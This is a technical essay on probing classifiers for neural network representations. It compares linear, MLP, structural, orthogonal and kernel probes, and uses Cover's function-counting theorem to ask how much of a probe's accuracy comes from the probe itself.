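# Linear, orthogonal and non-linear probes: separating what a model knows from what the probe learns

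## What a probe measures and why its own learning is a problem

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small model trained to predict some property of an input from the internal activations of a larger neural network. The larger network's weights do not change while the probe learns. Researchers use probes to find out what a network has learned in training, for instance whether a language model trained only to predict words also separates nouns from verbs. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors. Within a year, other groups had applied the idea to translation systems and image classifiers, and it is still among the most common ways to study the internals of large language models.

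A long-standing weakness of probing is that the probe itself learns. When it predicts a property well, the result may be due to what the network has learned, what the probe has learned, or both.

### From a sentence to a score

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers (activations) and passes them on. A representation is the vector of activations that a frozen model produces for an input at a given layer and position. In a language model, each word has roughly one such vector at every layer. Belinkov writes the original model as a function f that maps an input x to an output y, and the probe as a second function g that maps the representation of x at layer l to a property z. f need not have learned to output z.

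Part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb, adverb and so on, has long been the standard small example. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) gives a sentence from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of hand-labelled text, "Soon she was running the office". Its six tags are adverb, pronoun, past-tense verb, -ing verb, determiner and noun. To probe a language model for these tags, a researcher runs the sentence through the model and saves the vector for each word at a chosen layer. Each training example pairs one of these vectors with its tag, so the probe never receives the words themselves.

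A linear probe scores each tag by taking a weighted sum of the activations and adding a constant. Suppose the vector for "running" is (2, 1), the only tags are "verb" and "noun", and both constants are zero. With weights of 1 and 0, "verb" scores 2, and with weights of −1 and 1, "noun" scores −1. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities of about 95% for "verb" and 5% for "noun". Training adjusts the weights to make the correct tags more probable across the whole training set. The probe can be written as softmax(Ah + b), where h is the vector, A is a table of weights with one row per tag, and b holds the constants. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe adds one or more hidden layers with a non-linearity between layers, so it can capture combinations of activations that a weighted sum cannot.

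The researcher scores the probe on sentences not used in training, extracting their vectors in the same way and calculating the share of words the probe tags correctly. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this with ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in its context. They used 45 tags and 39,832 training sentences. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of held-out words correctly, and an MLP probe tagged 97.3%.

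A property is decodable from a representation when a stated family of probes can predict it on data not used for training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a plain-language companion to Hewitt and Liang's paper, divides the testable claim behind a probing score into five parts: the representation has features that predict the property, a specific family of functions can extract them, the functions are trained in a specific way on a specific dataset, the predictions are accurate on new examples, and they are more accurate than predictions from a baseline representation.

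### Two explanations of a high score

The last of those five parts matters a good deal for tagging, because 97.2% is less impressive than it looks. In lecture slides, Tsvetkov (2022) reports 92.34% accuracy on the same corpus for a rule that ignores context and assigns each word its most frequent tag in training. The test sections differ slightly, so the comparison is loose, but the probe beats this simple lookup by only about five points. *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* points out that counting word by word also raises any tagger's score, since punctuation and unambiguous words earn full credit. Good taggers at the time got only 55–57% of whole sentences right.

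One explanation of the probe's score is that ELMo's vectors explicitly encode part of speech. In that case, ELMo came to place nouns and verbs in different regions of the vector space as it learned to predict words, and the probe only had to find the boundary. The other explanation is that the vectors encode other information, above all which word each one represents, and the probe used the labels to learn the tagging task from that information.

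The companion post illustrates the rival explanation with a toy case. A language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, but a model's representations take only two values, M and N, which do not separate R from S. If the representations also carry each word's identity, as real vectors usually do, a probe can memorise which words are R and which are S, and tag both correctly. Readers would then conclude from the probe's score that the model distinguishes R from S, when that distinction exists only in the probe's weights.

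Testing on held-out data exposes a probe that has memorised whole sentences, but not one that has memorised each word's tag, because new sentences consist mostly of old words. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with enough labelled data can also read off the neighbouring words and memorise which configurations of words go with which tags.

How much of a task a probe can learn by itself depends on its capacity, the range of input-to-label mappings it can learn, including mappings unrelated to the probed model. Hewitt and Liang note that if a representation preserves everything in the sentence, a probe with enough capacity and labelled examples could learn any task. The companion post compares this to a camera, which hasn't learned to classify images just because a neural network can learn to classify its photographs.

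The same difficulty arises in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), which gave models written descriptions of a viewer turning left or right by stated angles and trained a linear probe at each layer. The probes recovered the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers. The paper concludes that the models encode both, but notes that this is unsurprising because the prompt states them. A more informative probe predicted which way the viewer faces after several turns, which has to be worked out because the text never states it. Its accuracy was lower throughout. In the models trained on images as well as text, it rose through the early and middle layers and then fell.

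Both explanations can be true of the same probe, and the dispute is over how much of its accuracy each one explains. The model's vectors may already separate most nouns from most verbs, while the probe learns to classify the hard cases from word identity.

### Three senses of "the model knows"

Part of the confusion is that people take a high probe score to mean different things. Belinkov found that researchers wrote of the "quality" of a representation, or the "readability" or "extractability" of its information, often without defining these terms. Such words can mean that the information is present, that it is easy to extract, or that the model uses it.

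Presence is the weakest of them. Information theory measures it as the mutual information between the property and the representation, or how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the property. The data processing inequality limits what presence can show. It states that if Y depends on X, and Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), so processing can lose information about X but never add any. The raw sentence therefore contains at least as much information about its parts of speech as any later layer, and a network could pass that information along without doing anything useful to it. The natural test of presence is the most powerful probe available. A failure is hard to interpret because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, low accuracy may mean that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to find it.

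Whether information is present and how easily it can be extracted are separate questions. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of a lion, shown once as an image and once as a hex dump, the file's raw bytes printed as characters. According to the paper, the hex dump contains more information, but only the image would let a person on the savannah escape in time. To test how easily information can be extracted, researchers restrict the probe's form or the amount of training data it gets, then check whether it still scores well. The result applies only to that kind of probe, because information that is easy for a linear probe to extract may be hard for the network's own later layers to use, and vice versa.

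The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, and no probing score establishes it. Researchers test this with an intervention, changing the representation partway through the model's computation and observing the output. Neuroscientists had already encountered the difference between information that can be decoded and information that is used. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which the category of a seen object could be decoded across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

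Artificial networks can also leave information unused when a probe reads it accurately, and use information that a probe reads poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied an image model that counts simple shapes. In the final layers, linear probes read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the positions where the shapes lay, but swapping in activations from another image at those positions no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse at the same positions, yet the swaps did change the answer. The experiment used one small model and synthetic images, so it doesn't show how often such mismatches occur.

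When a probe is right where the model's own answer is wrong, the model may have "known" the answer and failed to express it, or the probe may have learned the task itself. Sometimes the evidence supports the first explanation. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes could recover whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural from the hidden states of Pythia-6.9B, a language model with public training checkpoints, before the model's own output expressed it. Probes on the prompt tokens and on random features stayed near chance, so the hidden-state probes are unlikely to have simply learned the task from surface information.

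However, the comparison can mislead about where information is lost. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a model scores two answers and always picks the first, although its score for the second determines the right answer exactly. A probe on the internal state would be correct on every one of the model's errors, but so would a probe on the output scores, so the information is lost only when the model picks the highest score.

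### Thermometers and craftspeople

Researchers came to prefer linear probes early, and Alain and Bengio gave the best-known defence of that preference. They attached a linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network, trained the classifiers without changing the network, and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, and almost never rose from one block to the next.

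They kept the probes linear for two reasons. First, an image classifier's last layer is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the network to arrange its final representation in a form that weighted sums can separate. A linear probe measures how close each earlier layer has come to that form. Second, fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in an inferior local minimum, and the score depends less on luck or tuning. Later researchers relied more on a third reason, which Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, call the received wisdom of the field: if a probe is too complex, high accuracy may only mean that the probe has learned the task.

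The argument from the last layer is sound for that layer and for the labels on which the network trained, but it is weaker elsewhere. Alain and Bengio themselves describe linear separability in the intermediate layers as a by-product of training, and a language model's training does not directly reward it for making parts of speech linearly separable. Other researchers objected early on that useful properties might be encoded non-linearly, in which case a linear probe would miss them, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) rejects simplicity as an aim altogether. Some advocates also overestimated what linearity guarantees. Belinkov quotes Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, who feared that a complex probe might pick up features the network does not use, as if a linear probe could not. Yet Huang and Chang's linear probes read counts that the network was no longer using.

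Alain and Bengio warned that a probe might overfit on some early layers of the networks they studied, because those layers have millions of activations. Overfitting would make the probe's readings meaningless. Their results also showed that probes can improve from layer to layer before the network has learned anything. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across untrained layers, since random layers can make data easier to separate.

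Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes are less like thermometers than like craftspeople, whose results depend on both their materials and their own expressivity. The errors made by their linear and MLP probes support this. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun where the correct tag is singular, an error the linear probe made far less often. From reading through the errors by hand, Hewitt and Liang guess that the MLP found signs of plurality and signs of a proper name separately in the vector and combined them itself.

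A linear probe can also learn a task itself, though less capably than a non-linear one. Pimentel and colleagues observe that word identity is the most important single factor in simple tasks like tagging. If the vectors give each word its own direction, a linear probe can memorize each word's tag using only weighted sums. Linearity therefore limits what the probe can learn on its own but doesn't prevent such learning, and how much remains possible has to be measured.

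Researchers have tried to separate what a model knows from what the probe learns in several ways. Some have worked out mathematically what restricting the probe can guarantee. Others have trained probes on random labels or random syntax trees, where success can only come from the probe, or have compared different probes on one representation and different representations under one probe. Others have intervened on the representations themselves, and the most recent work has tested probes on kinds of data very different from their training data.

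## The probe designs and what each one restricts

A probe's design determines which functions of the activations it can learn. Researchers have narrowed that set by ruling out non-linearities, by limiting the rank of a weight matrix or the width of a hidden layer, and by making the probe measure distances between words instead of assigning labels. Some of these restrictions are weaker than their names suggest, and the formulas show which. In the formulas, h is one word's vector and d is the number of activations in it, which is 1,024 for both ELMo and the large version of BERT. Many probing papers study BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words.

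### Linear and MLP classifiers

The linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b), where the matrix A has k rows, one for each label. Training minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the training set, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. For 45 part-of-speech tags and 1,024 activations, A has 46,080 weights. The boundary between any two tags is flat, and moving h perpendicular to every row of A does not change the output.

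Hewitt and Liang restricted this design further by writing A as a product LR. The matrix R reduces h to ℓ numbers, and L computes the k scores from them, so the rank of A (the number of independent directions it can read) is at most ℓ. They tried ℓ = 2, 4, 10 and 45. Setting ℓ = 45 adds no restriction, because A has 45 rows and its rank cannot exceed 45. With ℓ = 10, the probe has 10,690 weights. One drawback is that the training problem is no longer convex, because L and R are multiplied together.

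A probe design can also restrict the input. On the first layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, a single probe that read every activation would take up several gigabytes. Alain and Bengio therefore gave their probes a fixed random subset of that network's activations, and in ResNet-50 they pooled each channel over all image positions. A poor score on an early layer may be partly due to information lost in this reduction.

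An MLP probe with one hidden layer computes softmax(W₂g(W₁h)), leaving out constants. Here g is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden width ℓ is the number of values W₁ produces. To see what g adds, suppose two activations, x and y, are each +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether they match. No weighted sum can separate the two cases, because the matching pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) average to (0, 0), and so do the mismatched pairs. An MLP can separate them with two hidden units, since g(x + y) + g(−x − y) equals 2 when the activations match and 0 when they don't.

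One argument for MLP probes is that linear probes miss whatever a model encodes non-linearly. Hewitt and Liang report another, that MLP probes tend to show the same trends as simpler ones. Yang and colleagues saw this in preliminary tests, where non-linear probes raised accuracy but didn't change the conclusions, and took it as one reason to keep to linear probes.

The hidden width limits an MLP much as the rank limits a linear probe. Hewitt and Liang's default of 1,000 hidden units gives about 1.07 million weights for tagging. With 10 hidden units, the MLP has 10,690 weights, the same number as the linear probe of rank 10, because W₁ and W₂ then have the same shapes as R and L. The two probes differ only in g, which the weight count doesn't reflect.

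Many recent MLP probes are far wider than that. The one in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), a study of how language models represent truthfulness, passes 4,096 activations through hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. It has about 1.09 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for its linear counterpart. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses probes with 1,024 hidden units and an output for every item in the model's vocabulary. But for each probe, it also trains an identical one on shuffled labels to see how much such a probe can memorise.

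Extra capacity can also make a probe perform worse on small datasets. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared probes for social bias in 72 settings across six language models, with 300 examples each. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The median difference in AUC from the linear probe was −0.015 for an MLP and −0.068 for a non-linear support vector machine. The paper concludes that with so few examples, non-linear probes lose more to variance than they gain from capturing additional structure. This is a reason to prefer linear probes on small datasets, even if the model encodes the information non-linearly.

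### The structural probe

Classifiers suit labels that belong to single words, but syntax also relates words to each other. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In its tree, "chef" is one link from "was", and "store" is four links away, although "store" comes right before "was" in the sentence.

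A probe can test for such a tree by predicting each word's parent. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe scores every word j in the sentence as a possible parent of word i by computing hⱼᵀAhᵢ, then applies softmax to the scores. The matrix A has d² weights, and swapping the two words generally changes the score.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, proposed a stricter test. Their structural probe learns one matrix B and computes a squared distance between each pair of words:

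P(i, j) = (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀBᵀB(hᵢ − hⱼ)

This is the ordinary squared distance between Bhᵢ and Bhⱼ. If T(i, j) is the distance in the tree and n is the number of words in the sentence, training adjusts B to minimise the following quantity, summed over all training sentences:

(1/n²) Σᵢⱼ |T(i, j) − P(i, j)|

Dividing by n² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating. To turn the distances into a tree, researchers compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Distances are the same in both directions, so they cannot show which of two linked words is the parent. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second probe, in which the squared length of a word's transformed vector, ‖Bh‖², approximates the word's depth, the number of links between it and the root.

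They used squared distances because these worked considerably better in practice, and geometry may explain why. If three words all depend on a fourth, each is one link from the fourth and two links from each of the others. With ordinary distances, the fourth word would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair, which is impossible for three separate points. Squared distances avoid this problem. If every link in a tree has length 1 and a direction perpendicular to all the other links, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between any two words equals the number of links between them.

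The probe includes the matrix B because a network has to represent many things besides syntax, so it probably uses only part of its representation space for syntax, and B can find that part. Hewitt and Manning accepted that a deep network would almost certainly parse better than their probe. They wanted to test the narrower claim that a single distance measure, the same for every sentence, captures how far apart all pairs of words are in the tree. The probe cannot use the rest of the sentence when it compares two words, or apply different rules to different constructions.

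Researchers can restrict B further by giving it fewer rows, which lowers its rank. Hewitt and Manning found no gain in parsing accuracy beyond 64 or 128 rows in any of the three models they studied. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applies a 64-row probe with the same kind of loss to newer language models. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an extension called the polar probe, which also predicts the direction and grammatical type of each link.

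### The orthogonal structural probe

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, rewrote the structural probe as a rotation followed by a separate scaling of each axis. They wanted to read the importance of each axis directly from its scaling factor, which is only possible if the rest of the transformation does no stretching.

The derivation starts from the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix as B = UDVᵀ. U and V are orthogonal matrices, meaning that their columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so UᵀU and VᵀV both equal the identity matrix I. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix rotates the space, possibly with a reflection, and leaves all lengths unchanged. D is zero except on its diagonal, so it only stretches or shrinks the axes. With x = hᵢ − hⱼ, the squared distance becomes

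P(i, j) = xᵀBᵀBx = xᵀVDUᵀUDVᵀx = xᵀVD²Vᵀx

U has dropped out because UᵀU = I. In geometric terms, U rotates the points after the stretching is over, and a rotation doesn't change the distances between points. Putting the diagonal of D into a scaling vector s gives the orthogonal structural probe:

P(i, j) = ‖s ⊙ Vᵀ(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The depth probe has the same form with h in place of the difference.

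For example, let the difference between two word vectors be (3, 1), and let V rotate the axes by 45 degrees. The difference's squared length of 10 is then split into 8 along one new axis and 2 along the other. If s is (0.5, 0), the probe multiplies the 8 by 0.25 and ignores the second axis, so it returns a squared distance of 2. The rotation matters in practice. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained only a scaling vector on BERT's original axes, the rank correlation with true dependency distances was 0.51, compared with 0.84 for the full probe.

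Gradient descent would not keep V orthogonal without help, so they added a penalty to the loss:

λ(‖VᵀV − I‖² + ‖VVᵀ − I‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The constraint is "soft" because V can deviate from orthogonality but is penalized for it. They set λ to 0.05 and found that values ten times larger or smaller gave the same results. They also reported that training converged faster with both penalty terms than with the first alone. For a square matrix, however, the two terms are always equal, so adding the second has the same effect as doubling λ.

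An optional penalty proportional to the L1 norm of s, the sum of its absolute values, pushes unneeded scaling factors to zero. This penalty relies on V staying orthogonal, because otherwise training could shrink s and enlarge V to compensate, lowering the penalty without changing any distance. Limisiewicz and Mareček therefore applied the L1 penalty only after the orthogonality penalty had fallen below 1.5.

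Most scaling factors went to zero in most experiments, even without the L1 penalty. The probe for dependency distance kept 189 of 1,024 axes, and the probe for a word's depth in the WordNet dictionary's "is a kind of" hierarchy kept 19. With the strongest L1 penalty, a single axis still gave a correlation of 0.82 with dependency depth, down from 0.86.

Splitting B also allows joint training, in which several tasks share one rotation V and each has its own scaling vector. Each training batch belongs to one task and updates V and that task's vector. The eight tasks were distance and depth for each of four structures: dependency trees, the WordNet hierarchy, word position and random trees. The shared rotation makes the axes comparable across tasks. Training eight ordinary structural probes and factoring each matrix afterwards would give eight different rotations, so axis 12 in one would not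 correspond to axis 12 in another.

When Limisiewicz and Mareček jointly trained probes on BERT's sixteenth layer, the probes selected 126 axes for dependency distance and 131 for distance in WordNet, with none in common. Dependency distance and word position shared 23 axes. The researchers concluded that this layer represents syntax and word meaning in separate subspaces, but cautioned that other annotation schemes might produce overlap. The separation almost disappeared in BERT's top layer.

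### What the orthogonal constraint restricts

For a single task, the constraint does not reduce the set of distances the probe can express. Both versions depend on B only through BᵀB. This matrix is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 free numbers, or 524,800 when d is 1,024. The orthogonal version has the same number. The first column of V has d − 1 free numbers because its length must be 1, the second has d − 2 because it must also be perpendicular to the first, and so on. These add up to d(d − 1)/2, or 523,776, and the scaling vector adds another 1,024.

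Limisiewicz and Mareček say that the two designs are mathematically equivalent, but they also state in their appendix that the orthogonal probe has fewer degrees of freedom than the original. It has fewer only if one counts all 1,048,576 entries of B, and about half of that freedom is the rotation U, which does not affect any distance. If the single-task versions behave differently, as they did when the orthogonal probe fitted random trees less closely, the difference must come from how they are trained.

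The two versions train differently, but the difference is smaller than Limisiewicz and Mareček imply. They write that their loss, unlike that of the original structural probe, is not convex. The original loss is convex in BᵀB but not in B, the matrix that Hewitt and Manning trained.

Sharing one rotation across tasks restricts the probe. With eight tasks, the joint probe has 531,968 free parameters, with 523,776 in its rotation and 8,192 in its scaling vectors. Eight separate probes would have 4,198,400, nearly eight times as many. The paper's appendix gives 523,766 for the joint probe, which does not match the paper's formula and may be a misprint of the count for the rotation alone.

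Under this restriction, all tasks have to use the same set of perpendicular axes, so two tasks can share an axis or use perpendicular ones, but they can't use directions at an angle in between. For example, suppose one property varies along (1, 0) and another along (1, 1), 45 degrees away. Two separate probes could each pick out the right direction, but no single rotation has both among its axes.

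The joint probe cannot show a partial overlap of that kind, which affects how to interpret the finding about syntax and word meaning. But if the true directions were far from perpendicular, forcing them onto common axes should have hurt accuracy. The correlation for dependency distance fell only from 0.842 to 0.832 when all eight tasks shared a rotation, so common axes seem to be a reasonable approximation.

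*Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes* (2021) trained a separate rotation for each language and shared the scaling vectors across all of them. Languages can therefore encode syntax along different directions, but each direction must have a counterpart of equal weight in every other language. The largest setting used eight rotations and four scaling vectors on 768-dimensional activations, for a total of 4,721,664 stored parameters.

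### The kernel structural probe

In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) considered the restriction to linear maps arbitrary, since there is no prior reason to expect BERT to store syntax in a form that a linear probe can read. An MLP would remove the restriction, but it would also have many more parameters, so they thought comparing it with a linear probe would be unfair. They used kernels instead, which made the probe non-linear without adding weights.

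A kernel κ(x, y) returns the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y), where φ is a non-linear map into another space, which may have infinitely many dimensions. Nobody has to calculate φ itself, because expanding the squared distance in the new space leaves only inner products:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = κ(x, x) − 2κ(x, y) + κ(y, y)

Let u = Bhᵢ and v = Bhⱼ. The linear kernel, u·v, gives back the original structural probe. White and colleagues tried three others:

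- polynomial: (u·v + c)ᵖ
- sigmoid: tanh(a(u·v) + b)
- radial basis function (RBF): exp(−‖u − v‖²/2σ²)

All of these probes learn a matrix B of the same size. The researchers also tried penalising either the sum of the squared entries of BᵀB, which keeps the entries small, or the sum of its diagonal entries, which favours a low rank.

Probes with the same number of parameters can differ in capacity. With p = 2 and c = 0, the polynomial kernel compares words by the products of their coordinates, so a two-dimensional vector (u₁, u₂) becomes (u₁², √2u₁u₂, u₂²). In the earlier example of two matching activations, this maps (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to one point, and the mismatched vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to another. A linear structural probe could merge both pairs only by setting B to zero, which would put all four vectors at the same point. For vectors with 1,024 coordinates, there are 524,800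 such products, and the kernel uses them all without adding weights.

A more extreme textbook example is a classifier that outputs the sign of sin(ωx). It has one parameter, ω, yet it can reproduce any labelling of suitably placed points. White and colleagues acknowledge the problem, saying that their probe is no more complex if parameter count is a good measure of complexity. They did not check its capacity with random labels, arguing that existing random-label tasks label words one at a time and don't apply to whole trees.

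The sigmoid kernel has a more basic flaw, since its formula does not always yield a distance. White and colleagues kept a and b positive, believing this would guarantee one. But if a = 1, b = 0.1, and u and v are the single numbers 1 and 2, the squared distance comes to about 0.80 − 1.94 + 1.00 = −0.14, and a squared distance cannot be negative. This may be part of why the sigmoid probe scored worst of the four in every language.

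For the RBF kernel, κ(x, x) is always 1, so the squared distance is

2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²/2σ²)

This quantity rises whenever the linear probe's distance rises. A minimum spanning tree depends only on the order of the distances, so for any given B the linear and RBF probes produce the same tree. The RBF probe recovered more correct links than the linear one in all six languages that White and colleagues tested. Since the linear probe can produce every tree the RBF probe can, the RBF probe must have learned a better B.

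The improvement may come from the shape of the RBF distance function. The squared distance never reaches 2, and its gradient shrinks towards zero as two words move apart. As White and colleagues point out, training therefore concentrates on words that are close together, which are the ones that determine the links. This makes the improvement weak evidence for their conclusion that BERT encodes part of its syntax non-linearly.

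Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, found the design unclear and could not reproduce it. They substituted a simpler one, which applies a non-linear function to each word's vector Bh separately, then measures the distance between the results. Their RBF formula, exp(−‖Bh‖²/2σ²), turns each word into a single number. A minimum spanning tree of points on a line is always a chain, so the formula as printed cannot produce a branching tree. Their code presumably does something different. Because theirs is a different probe, its results neither confirm nor refute those of White and colleagues.

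### The resemblance to attention

White and colleagues also offered an explanation for the RBF kernel's success, namely that it resembles BERT's attention mechanism. Attention determines how much the vector of one word contributes to the updated vector of another. The weight between words i and j is proportional to

exp((Khᵢ)ᵀ(Qhⱼ)/√m)

where K and Q are matrices BERT has learned and m is the number of dimensions they project into. To compare this with the RBF kernel, they expand ‖u − v‖² into ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v and assume that u and v both have length 1, which leaves 2 − 2u·v. With σ² set to √m, the kernel becomes

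exp(−1/√m) · exp(u·v/√m)

The first factor is a constant, and the second has the same form as the attention weight. White and colleagues infer that BERT may store syntax in a space suited to this calculation, which would help it attend to syntactically close words when filling in a missing one.

The argument depends heavily on the vectors having unit length, which nothing in the probe's training enforces. Otherwise, the RBF kernel has two extra factors that attention weights lack, and both shrink as the vectors get longer. The probe also applies the same matrix B to both words, while attention uses a different matrix for each, so the attention weight from i to j can differ from the weight from j to i. If the vectors do have unit length, the linear probe's squared distance is 2 − 2u·v, which depends on the same inner product, so the RBF kernel adds only the exponential.

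White and colleagues acknowledged another difficulty with their explanation, since they probed BERT's final layer, whose output does not go into any further attention. They answer that skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, keep the final vectors in roughly the same space as earlier ones. They present the whole explanation as a hypothesis and did not test it, for example by comparing the learned B with BERT's own K and Q.

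### Three meanings of "orthogonal"

Papers on probing use "orthogonal" for three different procedures. In Limisiewicz and Mareček's probe, the orthogonal matrix is a rotation learned from labelled data, such as distances in hand-annotated trees. It changes the axes so that the scaling vector can select among them, but it discards no information itself.

"Orthogonal" can also describe the relation between successive probes. *Null It Out* (2020) presents a method for removing a property, such as a person's gender, from a set of representations. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the property, then projects every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of directions that do not affect its scores. For a yes-or-no property and a classifier with weight vector w, this means subtracting (w·h/‖w‖²)w from each vector h. Other directions usually still partly predict the property,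 so the method trains a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeats the process. Each new classifier can use only directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Unlike a rotation, a projection permanently removes information.

The third use is a rotation that serves as an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a representation so that parts of it can match the variables of a hypothesised algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) learns this rotation with distributed alignment search. In the notation of *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, an orthogonal matrix Q turns the representation h into Qᵀh, and the first k coordinates stand for one variable. Researchers swap those coordinates between two inputs, rotate back, and let the model finish its computation. Training adjusts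 Q until the output changes as the algorithm predicts, so Q depends on the model's behaviour rather than a probe's predictions. Researchers choose k, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn it.

A scaling vector would add nothing to an alignment map, because stretching an axis before the swap and shrinking it again afterwards would leave the result unchanged. *Finding Alignments* notes that the map does not strictly have to be orthogonal either, but dropping all restrictions on its form creates the same problem as an overly powerful probe. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), sufficiently complex non-linear maps aligned an algorithm almost perfectly even with networks that could not perform the task.

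## What mathematics says about restricting a probe

Researchers use linear probes so that the probe doesn't learn the task itself. This restriction is less effective than generally thought when the model is wide and the dataset is small, because a linear probe has a weight for every activation. A counting argument from the 1960s shows how much such a probe can fit.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

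Suppose a researcher has N examples, each a vector of d activations, and labels each one plus or minus. There are 2ᴺ possible labellings. A linear probe with no constant term fits a labelling if some weight vector w makes w·h positive for every plus example and negative for every minus example. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labellings that such a probe can fit:

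C(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1

Here (N − 1 choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items from N − 1. The formula holds when the examples are in general position, meaning that no example is a weighted sum of d − 1 or fewer others.

The proof adds one example at a time. If the probe can fit a labelling of the first N examples, it can fit at least one label for the next. It can fit either label exactly when some boundary that separates the old examples also passes through the new one, since tilting that boundary slightly puts the new example on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so the probe can fit either label for C(N, d − 1) of the old labellings. Therefore C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1), and applying this repeatedly gives the formula. With two activations, the probe can fit 6 of the 8 labellings of three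 examples, and 8 of the 16 labellings of four.

A common width for language models is d = 4,096. With 4,096 examples or fewer, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and comes to 2ᴺ⁻¹, so the probe can fit all 2ᴺ labellings. With 8,192 examples, the sum includes the first half of the coefficients, and because the coefficients are symmetric, the probe can fit exactly half of all labellings. A constant term acts like one more activation that always equals 1, which raises the two thresholds to 4,097 and 8,194.

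Beyond that point, the probe quickly loses its ability to fit arbitrary labels. Cover showed that if a coin toss decides each new label, the number of examples the probe fits before its first failure has the same distribution as the number of tosses needed to get d heads. For d = 4,096 activations, the mean is 8,192 and the standard deviation is about 91.

Limiting the rank of the weight matrix, as Hewitt and Liang did, doesn't lower these thresholds for a yes-or-no property. Only the difference between the two rows of weights affects the answer, so a matrix of rank 1 can express every linear boundary. Requiring the probe to be linear does lower the thresholds. Cover's count also applies to curved boundaries whose formulas are linear in their weights. For example, a probe that reads 4,096 activations, every product of two activations and a constant has 8,394,753 weights, and it can fit half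 of all labellings of about 16.8 million examples. The linear probe's threshold is about 2,000 times lower, but still far above the size of many probing datasets.

### Probes trained on a few hundred prompts

With 300 prompts and 4,096 activations for each prompt, a linear probe can reach 100% training accuracy on any labels, real or shuffled, if the activation vectors are in general position, so its training accuracy is uninformative.

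Real activations may not be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, note that this assumption usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. They split such data into components and show that the capacity (the number of examples at which the probe can fit half of all labellings) is twice the smallest number of dimensions any component spans. If a model's vectors all lay in a flat 50-dimensional subspace, the capacity would be 100 instead of 8,192. But data with few intrinsic dimensions can still span many. A one-dimensional curve that keeps bending in new directions can span the whole space, in which case the capacity is still 8,192.

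Scoring the probe on held-out prompts rules out the simplest kind of memorisation. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, a probe that fitted 300 of them perfectly would still average 50% on new prompts. A probe that scores 90% on new prompts must have found some regularity shared by the training and held-out prompts.

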